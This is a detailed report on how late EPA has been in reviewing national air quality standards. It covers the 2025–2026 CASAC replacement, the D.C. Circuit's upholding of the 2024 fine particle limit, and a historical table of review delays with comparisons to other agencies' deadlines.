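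| Review | Last completed | Next due | Years overdue | Visible work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide, health | August 2011 | August 2016 | 10.3 | None |
| Lead, health and welfare | October 2016 | October 2021 | 5.1 | Draft policy assessment |
| Nitrogen dioxide, health | April 2018 | April 2023 | 3.6 | Review under way |
| Sulfur dioxide, health | March 2019 | March 2024 | 2.7 | None |
| Particulate matter, health | December 2020 | December 2025 | 1.0 | None on the five-year review |
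| Ozone, health and welfare | December 2020 | December 2025 | 0.9 | Two volumes of the review plan |
| Nitrogen oxides, sulfur oxides and particulate matter, welfare | December 2024 | December 2029 | Not yet due | None needed yet |

The best evidence that EPA has not started reviewing the health standards for carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide is a set of 2024 agency slides on the Health Effects Institute's website. The slides' list of active reviews includes nitrogen dioxide but not the health standards for carbon monoxide or sulfur dioxide. In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026) still described the reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide as ongoing.

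The lead review has progressed the most since the April survey. On December 4, Targeted News Service published a letter in which Battery Council International, a trade group, asked EPA for 90 more days to comment on the draft policy assessment. In 2024, EPA had expected to release that draft by the end of the year.

Whether the health review for particulate matter is overdue depends on how one counts the 2024 revision. EPA's slides list the review as complete in March 2024, when the agency published its tighter fine particle limit, and Jenner & Block did not list it as overdue. But EPA made that change by reconsidering its 2020 decision, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Kentucky*, a revision of that kind does not excuse EPA from the next thorough review. On that reading, six health reviews are late instead of five.

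### The ozone plan

Jenner & Block mistakenly wrote that EPA had not yet issued an Integrated Review Plan setting out the scope and schedule of its ozone review. EPA's planning page, *Ozone (O3) Standards*, links to two volumes of the plan dated December 2024, the ones that normally contain the timeline and the plan for the science assessment. EPA announced both in the Federal Register on December 20, 2024.

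The plan lacks its third volume, but that one normally comes later. For lead, it followed the first two by 14 months.

Jenner & Block were nevertheless right that the ozone review had barely begun. EPA's *Ozone (O3) Air Quality Standards* dates the call for studies to August 2023, the notice of the opening workshop to April 2024 and the request for panel nominees to July 2024. EPA last updated the page on December 11, 2025, 20 days before the review was due, and it listed no steps after the plan. At the pace of its review of the lead standards, EPA would need about a year to get from the plan to a draft science assessment and another year to finish it. It would then have to write the policy assessment and the rule.

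### The committee that left and the one that replaced it

Some of the delay is due to EPA going without its statutory advisers for more than a year. In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the administration dismissed every member of CASAC. EPA asked for nominations in May 2025 and received 64 names for the seven seats. In January 2026, the consulting firm ALL4's *2026 Air Quality Look Ahead* cited the empty committee as a reason to doubt that EPA would make much progress on its reviews that year.

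Administrator Lee Zeldin named the new members on March 9, 2026, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026). The chair is Louis Anthony Cox, a consultant who also led the committee during Trump's first term. The others are one official each from the Indiana and Texas environmental agencies, one employee each from the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons, a statistician with his own firm, and a retina surgeon. Zeldin said the two state officials would give the states a stronger voice.

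None of the seven is an academic researcher, although many academics were nominated (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). The retina surgeon, Brian Joondeph, holds the seat that the Act reserves for a physician. According to Joselow (2026), that seat had for 50 years gone to lung specialists, cardiologists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution.

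Replacing the committee is no longer unusual. Administrator Regan dismissed the Trump appointees in 2021, though within the year he appointed a new committee that included two of them. The 2025 case differed in the length of the vacancy and the new members' backgrounds. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, and the Environmental Protection Network responded by bringing former members together in an independent group that plans to publish its own reviews of EPA's assessments.

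The new CASAC held its first public meeting on July 22, 2026, and EPA scheduled four more by November 19. Before the July meeting, the Environmental Protection Network and its co-signers urged EPA to appoint expert panels for lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide. They pointed out that the last CASAC to work without panels had told EPA in an April 2019 letter, which Cox signed as chair, that it lacked the expertise for the job.

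### Why nobody has sued

Jenner & Block explained the lack of lawsuits by saying that environmental groups "seek to avoid an outcome of that review that they consider unfavorable." A deadline suit leaves the outcome to the Administrator, and the groups expect this Administrator to keep or weaken the limits. The firm quoted nobody from the groups, so its explanation is an informed inference.

A lack of money is a poor alternative explanation for the absence of suits, because the groups are still suing EPA over other Clean Air Act deadlines. The Center for Biological Diversity and the Center for Environmental Health, which brought the 2022 suit over the secondary standards, sued again in November 2025 because EPA had not acted on ozone plans from California and Colorado, according to Bloomberg Law's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Past Due Mojave Desert Ozone Review* (2025). Other groups sued in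 April 2026 to make EPA carry out the 2024 fine particle limit. A suit over a late review would be no harder to win, since EPA usually concedes that it missed the date.

All of those suits would enforce existing standards rather than reopen them. This could be because groups are avoiding new decisions, or because lawyers with limited time choose the cases that will clean up the air soonest. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a suit that will probably lead to a weaker limit is bound to be a low priority.

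The empty committee explains less about why nobody has sued. EPA would have had trouble finishing a review without CASAC in 2025, and a judge might have allowed it more time, but the missing advisers would not have excused a missed deadline. Zeldin had also filled the seats before Jenner & Block published its survey, but no suit over a late review appears to have followed by early December.

CASAC's new membership makes a weak decision more likely to survive a challenge from health groups. The D.C. Circuit's 2009 ruling against the annual fine particle limit relied heavily on CASAC's objections, and groups challenging a weak decision in 2028 might have no such objections to quote. A limit can still survive without CASAC's agreement, since the court upheld the 2008 ozone health limit although it was above CASAC's range. A lawyer writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles,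 therefore goes too far in arguing that agreement with CASAC "is both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review."

Timing also favors waiting, because groups can sue under the next president over the same missed deadline. The 2022 suit produced a decision in a little under three years. On that timetable, a suit filed in the spring of 2026 would have led to a decision around the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends, and the next review would not have been due until late 2033. A later Administrator could revise the standard sooner, but only if the Supreme Court lets the *Kentucky* ruling stand. EPA has also loosened a limit before, when it raised the ozone limit from 80 to 120 ppb in 1979.

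Avoidance does not explain every missing lawsuit. The carbon monoxide review was already more than four years late when President Biden took office, and the lead review came due nine months later. The groups had good reason to expect a sympathetic EPA for the next three years, yet nobody appears to have sued over either review. The most likely reason for carbon monoxide is that winning would have changed little. EPA was visibly working on the lead review, which may have been enough to satisfy the groups. The survey's explanation is strongest for ozone, whose deadline passed under the current administration and whose last review the same groups had challenged in court.

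Industry hasn't sued either, though a company that expected a weaker standard would have a motive to bring a deadline suit. Industry groups have mostly sought more time, as the battery recyclers did in the Missouri lead case and Battery Council International did again in December. They can also press their case with a friendly EPA without a court order. So neither side currently wants a judge to set a date, and the Act doesn't assign anyone else to ask for one.

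## The 2024 fine particle standard, revised outside the five-year cycle

Since the first five-year deadline in 1980, EPA appears to have finished only one revision of a national air quality standard without a thorough review. That was in 2024, when it cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 µg/m³, a little over three years after deciding to keep it at 12. The D.C. Circuit upheld the cut in June 2026, although by then EPA had asked the court to strike it down.

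### The December 2020 decision

The thorough review of the particulate matter standards was due in January 2018. EPA finished it in December 2020, on the timetable that followed Administrator Pruitt's memo, and left every limit unchanged.

CASAC's seven members, who had told EPA in 2019 that they lacked the expertise to do the job without a panel, could not agree on what to advise about the annual limit. According to the D.C. Circuit, some wanted to keep 12 because they thought the evidence linking fine particles to death and serious illness was still too uncertain. Others wanted a lower limit, citing recent studies that found a link in areas whose long-term average was below 12, and studies in which the link remained after researchers left out estimated exposures above 12.

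Administrator Andrew Wheeler sided with the first group. Each study reports an average concentration for the people it followed. Wheeler averaged these figures across the American studies that relied on ground monitors and got 13.5, which was above the existing limit. In 2012, EPA had instead looked at studies that found harm at averages between 12.8 and 14.8 and set the limit just below the lowest. Wheeler's method gave less weight to the studies done in the cleanest air, which had worried the other CASAC members.

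### A supplement in place of a new assessment

Several groups challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit. President Biden took office the next month and ordered agencies to review a list of earlier decisions, including this one. In June 2021 EPA, now under Administrator Michael Regan, announced that it would reconsider the 2020 decision because the limits might not protect public health.

EPA kept its 2019 science assessment as the foundation and wrote a supplement on studies that appeared after the assessment's cutoff date. Staff chose studies that bore on whether the limits were adequate, or on topics where the science had changed. According to the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which 25 states later filed in the Supreme Court, the supplement included studies with newer methods for separating the effect of particles from other influences,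 experiments on the heart and blood vessels, and research on COVID-19 and on differences by race and income. Staff did not reassess subjects where they expected to find little new. CASAC said such a narrow scope would not suit science assessments in general.

EPA published the supplement and a new policy assessment in May 2022. This time CASAC agreed unanimously that 12 µg/m³ was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. Regan had replaced most of the committee in 2021, which may explain much of the change. But one of the two members who had also served in 2020 had favored keeping 12 then and now found it inadequate.

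Regan signed the new limit of 9 on February 7, 2024. He did not change the 24-hour limit for fine particles or the PM10 limits. Like his predecessors in 2012, he looked for the lowest average concentration among the key American studies. The lowest was 9.3, from a study published after the 2019 assessment closed, and he set the limit slightly below it. He also gave weight to studies that estimate exposure by combining monitor readings with models.

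Industry groups thought Regan's own evidence supported a limit of 10. EPA had acknowledged that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the study averages, or 10.7 to 11.0, would generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Regan answered that he wanted to protect people who live where concentrations are highest, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that reason.

The states argue that little had changed since 2020 except the Administrator. They count only two new studies based on ground monitors, only one of which reported an average below 12. Many of the earlier uncertainties remained, and EPA wrote that it had decided to give them less weight. The states' count omits studies that combine monitors with models, which Regan considered an advance. Still, the states have a point, because two more studies would probably not have changed Wheeler's average of 13.5 much.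 Under the 2012 method, though, one good study with an average of 9.3 was enough to call a limit of 12 into question. The new limit therefore depended on both the new evidence and the return to the older method.

### How much time the shortcut saved

EPA finished the supplement 11 months after its announcement and signed the final rule 32 months after the announcement. Its two previous particulate matter reviews had taken about five and a half years and six years. The lead review is a closer comparison because it ran at the same time. Its science assessment alone took more than three and a half years.

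EPA saved time only on the science. After May 2022 it still had to write a proposal, take comments and answer them, as it would in a thorough review, and those steps took another 21 months. In 2012, under a court order, EPA went from proposal to final rule in six months.

A revision of this kind is not always faster than a full review. EPA completed its accelerated ozone review of 2018 to 2020 in 30 months, three months less than it took to announce, write and publish the fine particle revision. It saved time on ozone by reducing outside scrutiny, and on fine particles by narrowing the subject.

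The evidence lag was about two years, counting from CASAC's unanimous finding in the spring of 2022, or a little over three years, counting from 2020, when some members wanted a lower limit. The previous cut, from 15 to 12, came more than seven and a half years after CASAC opposed keeping the old limit.

### EPA changes sides

Industry groups and the 25 states challenged the 2024 rule in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that EPA had no power to reconsider the 2020 decision because section 109(d)(1) already set out when and how to revisit a standard. If the rule was a revision rather than a reconsideration, they said, EPA first had to do a thorough review, which EPA admitted it had not done.

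EPA defended the rule in its brief and at oral argument in December 2024. Two months later, under President Trump's new Administrator, Lee Zeldin, it asked the judges to put the case on hold, and in later requests it said it planned to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it dropped that plan and took the challengers' side, agreeing that every revision requires a thorough review. It asked the court to strike down the rule and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant."

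Vacating the rule would have brought back the limit of 12 at once. To do the same through a new rule, EPA would have had to publish a proposal, answer comments, explain scientifically why 9 was too strict, and get advice from CASAC, which had no members at the time. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law program, Vargas (2026) describes the motion as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules it no longer wants to defend.

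The health groups that had joined the case to support the rule asked the judges to decide it anyway. On June 26, 2026, all three judges voted to uphold the rule.

### How the court read the two sentences

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the panel, began by treating the rule as a revision because it changed a standard, though EPA had titled it a "reconsideration." The judges therefore did not have to decide how far EPA's power to reconsider old decisions goes.

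Ginsburg then traced the power to revise to section 109(b). Since 1970, that section had let EPA revise a standard at any time, and he found nothing in the first sentence of section 109(d)(1), the five-year duty added in 1977, that took that power away.

The second sentence allows EPA to act "earlier or more frequently than required under this paragraph." The challengers argued that the last three words apply the thorough-review requirement to early revisions. Ginsburg read them as referring only to the five-year timing and gave weight to the absence of the word "thorough" from the sentence. He also cited section 108(c), which requires EPA to update its scientific criteria "from time to time" and does not mention a thorough review.

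At oral argument, the industry lawyers narrowed their position, saying EPA would have to thoroughly review only the science behind the one standard it wanted to change. The D.C. Circuit thought that even this would defeat the purpose of the law. EPA knew by 2021 of particular studies likely to affect the fine particle limit, and reviewing others that were unlikely to matter "could delay but not improve the result."

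The text leaves some room for disagreement. The states argue that a specific provision normally controls a general one, so the 1977 procedure should govern every revision made under the 1970 power. Ginsburg's reading also means that the second sentence only confirms something EPA could already do. But the states' reading is harder to believe, because it means Congress took away EPA's existing ability to act quickly, without saying so, in an amendment meant to keep the standards current.

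The states also object that the court relied on a provision EPA never invoked, since courts may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave. They say a judge first suggested the theory at oral argument. But the opinion quotes EPA's 2024 response to comments, in which the agency said it understood section 109(b) to authorize the Administrator to revise the standards. EPA had at least named the provision, though the states are probably right that it relied more on section 109(d)(1).

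### Whether each administration can reopen the last one's decision

The states mainly worry that an Administrator who disagrees with a predecessor can now change a standard without waiting or looking at all the evidence. They write in their petition that the five-year process could become "an empty formality." A lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which leads the industry side, said the ruling lets "administrations of both parties" upend the rules.

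The judges replied that an early revision must still meet the health test in section 109(b) and rest on reasons that a court can check. They thought Regan's revision did both. He had acknowledged that his predecessor saw the evidence differently, and he relied on new studies, CASAC's unanimous finding and a reassessment of the older studies. The states had also claimed that Biden's order to review the 2020 decision showed a hidden climate agenda. The judges found nothing in the record to support this, and noted that the states did not accuse CASAC of improper motives.

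The states answer that the court's check is weak. They say the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a decision to tighten a health standard on the ground that the science did not justify it. In the closest case they mention, the 1999 ruling against the PM10 limits, the court objected to a missing explanation that EPA later supplied. Judges have been tougher on decisions to leave a limit alone, as in 2009, so the check does seem to work better against those decisions than against decisions to tighten.

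A thorough review would not prevent reversals, however. Wheeler's CASAC and Regan's CASAC read the same ozone assessment and gave opposite advice, and a new Administrator can always reach a new judgment at the end of a five-year review. A thorough review would also take more time, and the three early revisions EPA has attempted were already slow. The ozone efforts that began in 2009 and 2021 ended without a new limit, and the third revision took most of a presidential term.

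The objection is more serious when EPA wants to loosen a limit. Under the court's reading, Zeldin can raise the limit above 9 without a thorough review, which he could not do under the reading that EPA adopted in November 2025. Vargas lists a new rulemaking to rescind the 2024 rule among EPA's options. Zeldin would have to explain why the study at 9.3 and CASAC's unanimous advice should count for less, but he has since appointed a new committee that might give him different advice.

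### When the next thorough review was due

For particulate matter, the two ways of counting the deadline give dates 13 days apart. Five years from the decision published on December 18, 2020 is December 18, 2025, and the deadline under the fixed calendar is December 31, 2025. The deadline moves to March 2029 only if the 2024 rule counts as a review, as EPA treated it in its 2024 slides.

The ruling makes that hard to defend. Challengers had warned that early revisions would undermine the five-year duty, and the judges replied that an early revision does not excuse the next thorough review. They did not name a date, because nobody in the case had asked for one, so another court might treat the remark as less than binding. But EPA has conceded that the 2022 supplement was not a thorough review, so it would have difficulty claiming otherwise in a deadline suit.

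EPA also has work left to do in the review, because the supplement updated only some subjects and the agency still relies on a 2019 assessment for the rest. The industry groups say EPA put off some available studies until the next five-year review.

The table lists the two thorough reviews and the early revision between them, counted as in the earlier tables.

| Decision | Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Annual limit |
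|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough review | January 2018 | December 2020 | 2.9 | Pruitt's memo | Kept at 12 |
| Off-cycle revision | No deadline | March 2024 | None | EPA's own choice | Cut to 9 |
| Thorough review | December 2025 | Not finished | 1.0 so far | No known suit | None yet |

### The petitions to the Supreme Court

The states and the industry groups filed separate petitions on August 28, 2026, each asking whether EPA may revise a standard early without a thorough review and whether it must consider costs before deciding to do so.

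The states' cost argument is narrower than the one the D.C. Circuit rejected. They now stress that *Whitman*, the source of the rule against considering cost, involved a mandatory five-year review, and they want EPA to weigh cost and feasibility when it chooses to act early. If they won only on that point, an Administrator would have to consider cost when updating a standard ahead of schedule but ignore it in a review that was five years late.

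Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief* summarizes a brief that the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, joined in support of the petitions. The brief argues that many places cannot meet the limit because wildfires account for 44 percent of the particles nationwide. Under settled D.C. Circuit precedent, whether a limit can be met matters only at the enforcement stage. States can also ask EPA to discount smoke from exceptional events, but they say that preparing those requests is expensive.

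The petitioning states point out that only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to national air standards, so the usual reason for the Supreme Court to take a case, disagreement among appeals courts, can't arise. EPA is formally their opponent but sided with them in the D.C. Circuit, so the rule's main defenders would be the other states and health groups that intervened. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision on either petition by early December.

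If the Court took the case and struck down the 2024 rule, the limit would presumably return to 12. EPA could then tighten it only through a thorough review, which was due in December 2025.

### Naming the areas that fail the standard

A new limit does little for areas that already have dirty air until EPA officially lists them as violating it. States had a year from the signing of the 2024 rule to recommend which of their areas to list, and EPA had two years to decide. The Act allows up to one more year, but only for areas where EPA has too little information. EPA missed the February 7, 2026 deadline.

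Meanwhile, the limit already applied to companies seeking permits for new or modified plants, including those whose applications were pending when EPA finished the rule. The states complain that this holds up construction. Existing polluters in violating areas face no comparable pressure until EPA lists those areas, because states don't have to write clean-up plans until then. The listing also requires large new plants to offset their pollution with cuts elsewhere.

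Seventeen health and environmental groups gave EPA notice three days after the deadline passed and filed their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* in the Northern District of California on April 13. A coalition of state and local governments followed on April 24. EPA asked the court to wait until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the limit itself. The D.C. Circuit ruled in June, and three weeks later, on July 17, Judge Gilliam ordered EPA to name the areas by February 6, 2027.

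His date is one day less than a year after the missed deadline, so EPA got about as much extra time as the Act allows when information is missing. A lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, said in the Center for Biological Diversity's announcement that EPA's own scientists expected the limit to save 4,500 lives a year. Those benefits depend on the clean-up, so each year of delay in naming the areas probably postpones some of them.

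EPA must give a state 120 days' notice before changing the state's recommendations, so it would have needed to send any such notices by about October 9. Lotshaw (2026), in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, reported on September 3 that the agency was appealing the order, and no court appears to have suspended the deadline since. States must submit their clean-up plans within 18 months of the listing. If EPA meets the judge's deadline, the plans will be due around August 2028, four and a half years after Regan signed the limit.

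## How late the reviews have been, and why

Since the first five-year deadline, at the end of 1980, EPA has completed 22 thorough reviews of its health standards for air pollution, only one of them on time. The median review was 4.6 years late, so a cycle that Congress set at five years has in practice taken nearly ten years.

### Every completed review since 1980

In the table, a review is due five years after the Federal Register published the previous decision on that pollutant, and finished when it published the next one. Five pollutants had no completed review by the end of 1980, so their first review was due on December 31 of that year. Ozone's first five-year period starts with the review that EPA finished in February 1979.

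For example, EPA published its decision to keep the nitrogen dioxide standard on October 8, 1996, so the next review was due on October 8, 2001. EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Nitrogen Dioxide* (2010) appeared on February 9, 2010, which was 3,046 days, or 8.3 years, late. Using the dates the Administrator signed the decisions instead of the publication dates would usually change the result by only a few weeks.

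Most of these reviews covered both the health and welfare standards. The three rows marked "welfare" are separate reviews, counted from EPA's last decision on the sulfur dioxide welfare standard.

| Pollutant | Due | Finished | Years late | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | December 1980 | June 1985 | 4.5 | Kept |
| Carbon monoxide | December 1980 | September 1985 | 4.7 | Health limits kept, welfare limits revoked |
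| Particulate matter | December 1980 | July 1987 | 6.5 | Replaced by PM10 limits |
| Ozone | February 1984 | March 1993 | 9.1 | Kept |
| Sulfur dioxide, welfare | December 1980 | April 1993 | 12.3 | Kept |
| Carbon monoxide | September 1990 | August 1994 | 3.9 | Kept |
| Sulfur dioxide | December 1980 | May 1996 | 15.4 | Kept |
| Nitrogen dioxide | June 1990 | October 1996 | 6.3 | Kept |
| Ozone | March 1998 | July 1997 | 0.6 early | Replaced by an eight-hour limit |
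| Particulate matter | July 1992 | July 1997 | 5.0 | First PM2.5 limits |
| Particulate matter | July 2002 | October 2006 | 4.2 | 24-hour PM2.5 limit cut |
| Ozone | July 2002 | March 2008 | 5.7 | Cut to 75 ppb |
| Lead | December 1980 | November 2008 | 27.9 | Cut tenfold |
| Nitrogen dioxide | October 2001 | February 2010 | 8.3 | One-hour limit added |
| Sulfur dioxide | May 2001 | June 2010 | 9.1 | Replaced by a one-hour limit |
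| Carbon monoxide | August 1999 | August 2011 | 12.1 | Kept |
| Nitrogen and sulfur oxides, welfare | April 1998 | April 2012 | 14.0 | Kept |
| Particulate matter | October 2011 | January 2013 | 1.2 | Annual PM2.5 limit cut |
| Ozone | March 2013 | October 2015 | 2.6 | Cut to 70 ppb |
| Lead | November 2013 | October 2016 | 2.9 | Kept |
| Nitrogen dioxide | February 2015 | April 2018 | 3.2 | Kept |
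| Sulfur dioxide | June 2015 | March 2019 | 3.7 | Kept |
| Particulate matter | January 2018 | December 2020 | 2.9 | Kept |
| Ozone | October 2020 | December 2020 | 0.2 | Kept |
| Nitrogen and sulfur oxides and particulate matter, welfare | April 2017 | December 2024 | 7.7 | Sulfur dioxide limit replaced, others kept |

The 22 health reviews range from seven months early to almost 28 years late. They average 6.3 years late, though the first lead review alone adds about a year to that figure. The median is 4.6 years late, or 5.0 if the three welfare reviews are included.

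EPA changed the standard in ten of the health reviews and kept it in 12. The reviews that led to a change were a median of 5.4 years late, compared with 4.2 years for the others. This only weakly supports the idea that EPA delays reviews likely to end in a stricter limit, because the gap is small and the outcome of the review of the lead standard was uncertain for most of the time it was late.

These figures understate the problem because they cover only finished reviews. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) treats a rule that never appears as the extreme case of delay, and an average of finished reviews leaves such cases out. The table omits the carbon monoxide review, which was due in 2016 and would be the fourth latest of the health reviews if EPA finished it now.

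### The same record on the fixed calendar

Under the dates set in the statute, ten deadlines have passed for each of six pollutants, or 60 in all. EPA has completed 23 thorough reviews of the health standards, including the 1979 ozone review: six for ozone, five for particulate matter, four for nitrogen dioxide, three each for carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide, and two for lead. No pollutant had two reviews in the same five-year period, so on the reading most generous to EPA, it met 23 deadlines and missed the other 37 altogether.

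Under the add-five method, EPA always completes its reviews, though nearly always late. On the fixed calendar, more than half of the reviews never happened. The missing reviews are also clustered. EPA completed no thorough review of a health standard from 2001 to 2005 or from 2021 to 2025.

A stricter reading would count each review toward the oldest deadline that EPA had not yet met. The 2020 ozone review, two months late under the add-five method, would then be the one due in 2005, and 15 years late. Few people count this way, but it shows how much delay the add-five method leaves out.

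### Other counts of missed deadlines

William Yeatman (2013), in *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions about Agency Competence*, similarly compared the date of each rule since 1993 in three Clean Air Act programs with its statutory deadline. He found that 196 of 200 rules were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or 5.7 years. Yeatman was at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes much EPA regulation. The institute used the results to argue that EPA should not take on new duties, such as limiting greenhouse gases, while neglecting old ones.

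His appendix lists 12 late reviews of air quality standards, and ten of his day counts agree with the table above. The other two differ because he counted from different dates. For lead, he counted from the 1978 standard, which gives 25.1 years instead of 27.9. For sulfur dioxide, he counted from a 1973 decision, which put the deadline in 1978, two years before the first one Congress set. According to EPA's *Timeline of Sulfur Dioxide National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, that decision concerned only the welfare standard. The two errors roughly cancel out. On his figures, the 12 reviews were an average of nine years late, a worse record than that of the other programs he studied.

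The Competitive Enterprise Institute's larger study, *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, covered more than 1,000 deadlines in every major program for factories, power plants and other fixed sources. EPA missed 84 percent of them, by 4.3 years on average. EPA was on average 7.8 years late on rules for whole industries but 1.9 years late in reviewing states' clean-up plans, so the overall average depends on how many of each kind the study included.

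The institute's politics don't seem to have distorted the basic finding. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, is on the other side of most of these disputes, but one of its lawyers told a House subcommittee that EPA had a "consistent history" of missing even ten-year deadlines (*Testimony of John D. Walke*, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA had completed most of the actions required by the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, but many of them late.

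Other agencies are late too, though less often. Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half the total. Mastrodimos (2023) gives the same number in a law review note. *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*, from the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, also reports that agencies missed about half, so all three may rely on the same data. The R Street Institute also found that agencies met almost 80 percent of court deadlines. They probably do better with these partly because they often help choose the dates.

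These counts don't show how much slower agencies would be without a deadline. Gersen and O'Connell tried to answer that question in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), using data they assembled on agency rules. They found that deadlines generally speed agencies up, but only modestly. They also found that Congress tends to attach deadlines to the more important rules and imposes most of them on a handful of agencies. Agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. EPA has not finished a review of an air quality standard this way.

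Gersen and O'Connell also warn that a deadline moves staff and money away from work that has no deadline. An agency with too many deadlines might therefore reasonably miss many of them, but that explanation is hard to believe for a review that runs ten years late.

### Three other periodic duties

Congress has written similar review duties into other laws, and their records help to separate the effect of the review interval from the effect of what the agency must do by the deadline.

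The eight-year reviews of rules on toxic air pollutants are the closest comparison, because the same EPA air office does them under the same Act. Every eight years, EPA must review its limits for each type of industrial plant and revise them as necessary. Yeatman's appendix lists 23 such reviews that EPA had finished late by July 2013, and only one that it appears to have finished on time. The late reviews were a median of 5.2 years late, with a range of 3.3 to 9.7 years. The longer interval did not make EPA more punctual, but the workload is also much larger. Yeatman counted 164 categories of plant, or about 20 reviews a year, while the air quality standards require little more than one a year.

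Since 1996, the law has required EPA to review each national drinking water standard at least every six years. EPA announced the results in 2003, 2010, 2017 and 2024, or about every seven years. This is a much better record than for air, but the duty is much lighter. EPA screens all the standards together to see which ones might need revision, then makes any changes in separate rulemakings, where the longer delays occur. In 2010 it picked out four contaminants, including the solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene, but it had still not revised their limits when it announced the 2024 results.

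The Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for appliances. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office reported that the department had missed all 34 deadlines Congress had set for those standards, some by as much as 15 years. Later that year, Congress added a recurring requirement that, within six years of issuing a standard, the department either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that none is needed. The department fell behind on those reviews too, and in 2020 states and advocacy groups sued over about two dozen products. Unlike EPA, the department may not weaken an existing standard, so a group that forces an appliance review does not risk getting a looser limit.

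### Where the time goes

How late a review finishes depends on how long EPA waits before starting and how long the review then takes. Adding the two and subtracting five years gives the figure in the table. For the sulfur dioxide review that ended in 2010, EPA waited ten years and then worked for four, so it finished nine years late. For the particulate matter review that ended in 2006, it waited three months and worked for nine years, so it finished four years late. The two delays have different causes, and reducing one would not necessarily reduce the other.

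The volume of science mainly affects the working time. EPA cited the amount or complexity of the science when it left new studies out of its 1993 ozone decision and when it asked for a slower lead schedule. But the pollutants with the most new research have had the most reviews and the shortest delays. The median review was 2.6 years late for ozone, 4.2 for particulate matter and 9.1 for sulfur dioxide. These medians are rough because each pollutant has had so few reviews, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if more science caused longer delays. Public attention may matter more, since people also care most about ozone and fine particles.

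The effect of staff and money is harder to assess. Walke described EPA as "insufficiently funded and under-staffed." Yeatman agreed that the agency has limited resources for its duties, so the two sides differ mainly about who is to blame. The Competitive Enterprise Institute blames EPA, saying the agency has never made Clean Air Act deadlines a priority in its budget planning. It also says, wrongly, that EPA has never asked Congress for relief from them. In 1990 EPA asked Congress to move the particulate matter deadline to 1998, and Congress refused. The institute's complaint about greenhouse gas rules doesn't fit the dates well, because EPA took on that work from 2009, after most of the longest delays had built up.

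EPA seems able to finish any one review in less than five years. It has done so at least five times: in the 1997 reviews of ozone and particulate matter, the 2008 lead review, the 2010 sulfur dioxide review and the 2020 ozone review. In each case a judge or the Administrator was pressing for a completion date. It is less clear that EPA could keep up that pace for all six pollutants at once. The closest it has come is five reviews in five years, from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2016 to 2020.

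Changes of administration delay reviews under both parties. EPA published six of the 22 reviews under President Clinton, six under Obama, four in Trump's first term, and three each under Reagan and George W. Bush. It published none under George H. W. Bush or Biden. The pace was fastest in Trump's first term, helped by two deadline suits from 2016 and the shortened ozone review. Biden's EPA spent much of its effort reconsidering the two December 2020 decisions instead of starting new reviews.

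A five-year cycle always includes at least one presidential inauguration, and a new Administrator may change the process, replace the advisers or reopen the last decision. Walke blames this turnover and a cumbersome process for stretching the real cycle to eight to ten years, which roughly matches the table. His testimony also criticized "the current administration" for quietly announcing that it would not finish the next ozone review until 2030, but the plan he cited dates from December 2024, when Biden was still president.

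The remaining explanation is the lack of any automatic penalty for delay. Congress has used such penalties elsewhere. Its 1984 hazardous waste amendments gave EPA at least 44 deadlines, according to a court ruling that Mastrodimos cites. Under some of them, if EPA had not set treatment standards for a waste by a certain date, companies were automatically banned from disposing of it on land. EPA issued those standards largely on schedule. The bans gave industry, which would otherwise have wanted delay, a reason to want the rules finished.

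The hazardous waste program is limited evidence because it is a single case and its rules were one-time tasks, not recurring reviews. Still, the lack of a penalty for missing deadlines explains the long waits before reviews begin better than anything else. Neither the science nor the process prevented EPA from opening a sulfur dioxide review between 1996 and 2006. Once a review is under way, the main problem is the length of the process.

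### What the process changes of 2006 and 2009 achieved

EPA has tried to fix the process. In December 2005, its Deputy Administrator, Marcus Peacock, asked for what EPA calls a "top-to-bottom review" of how the agency sets air quality standards. A working group reported in April 2006, EPA held a public workshop in June, and Peacock announced a new process in December. One change replaced the staff paper with a Federal Register notice. The judge in the Missouri lead case refused to accommodate that change, and Administrator Lisa Jackson reversed it in May 2009.

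Reviews have been less late since then. The 15 due before 2006 were a median of 6.3 years late, and the seven completed reviews due afterward were a median of 2.9 years late. Six health reviews due since 2006 are unfinished and already late. Even if EPA had completed all six in early December 2026, the median for the later group would still have been 2.9 years.

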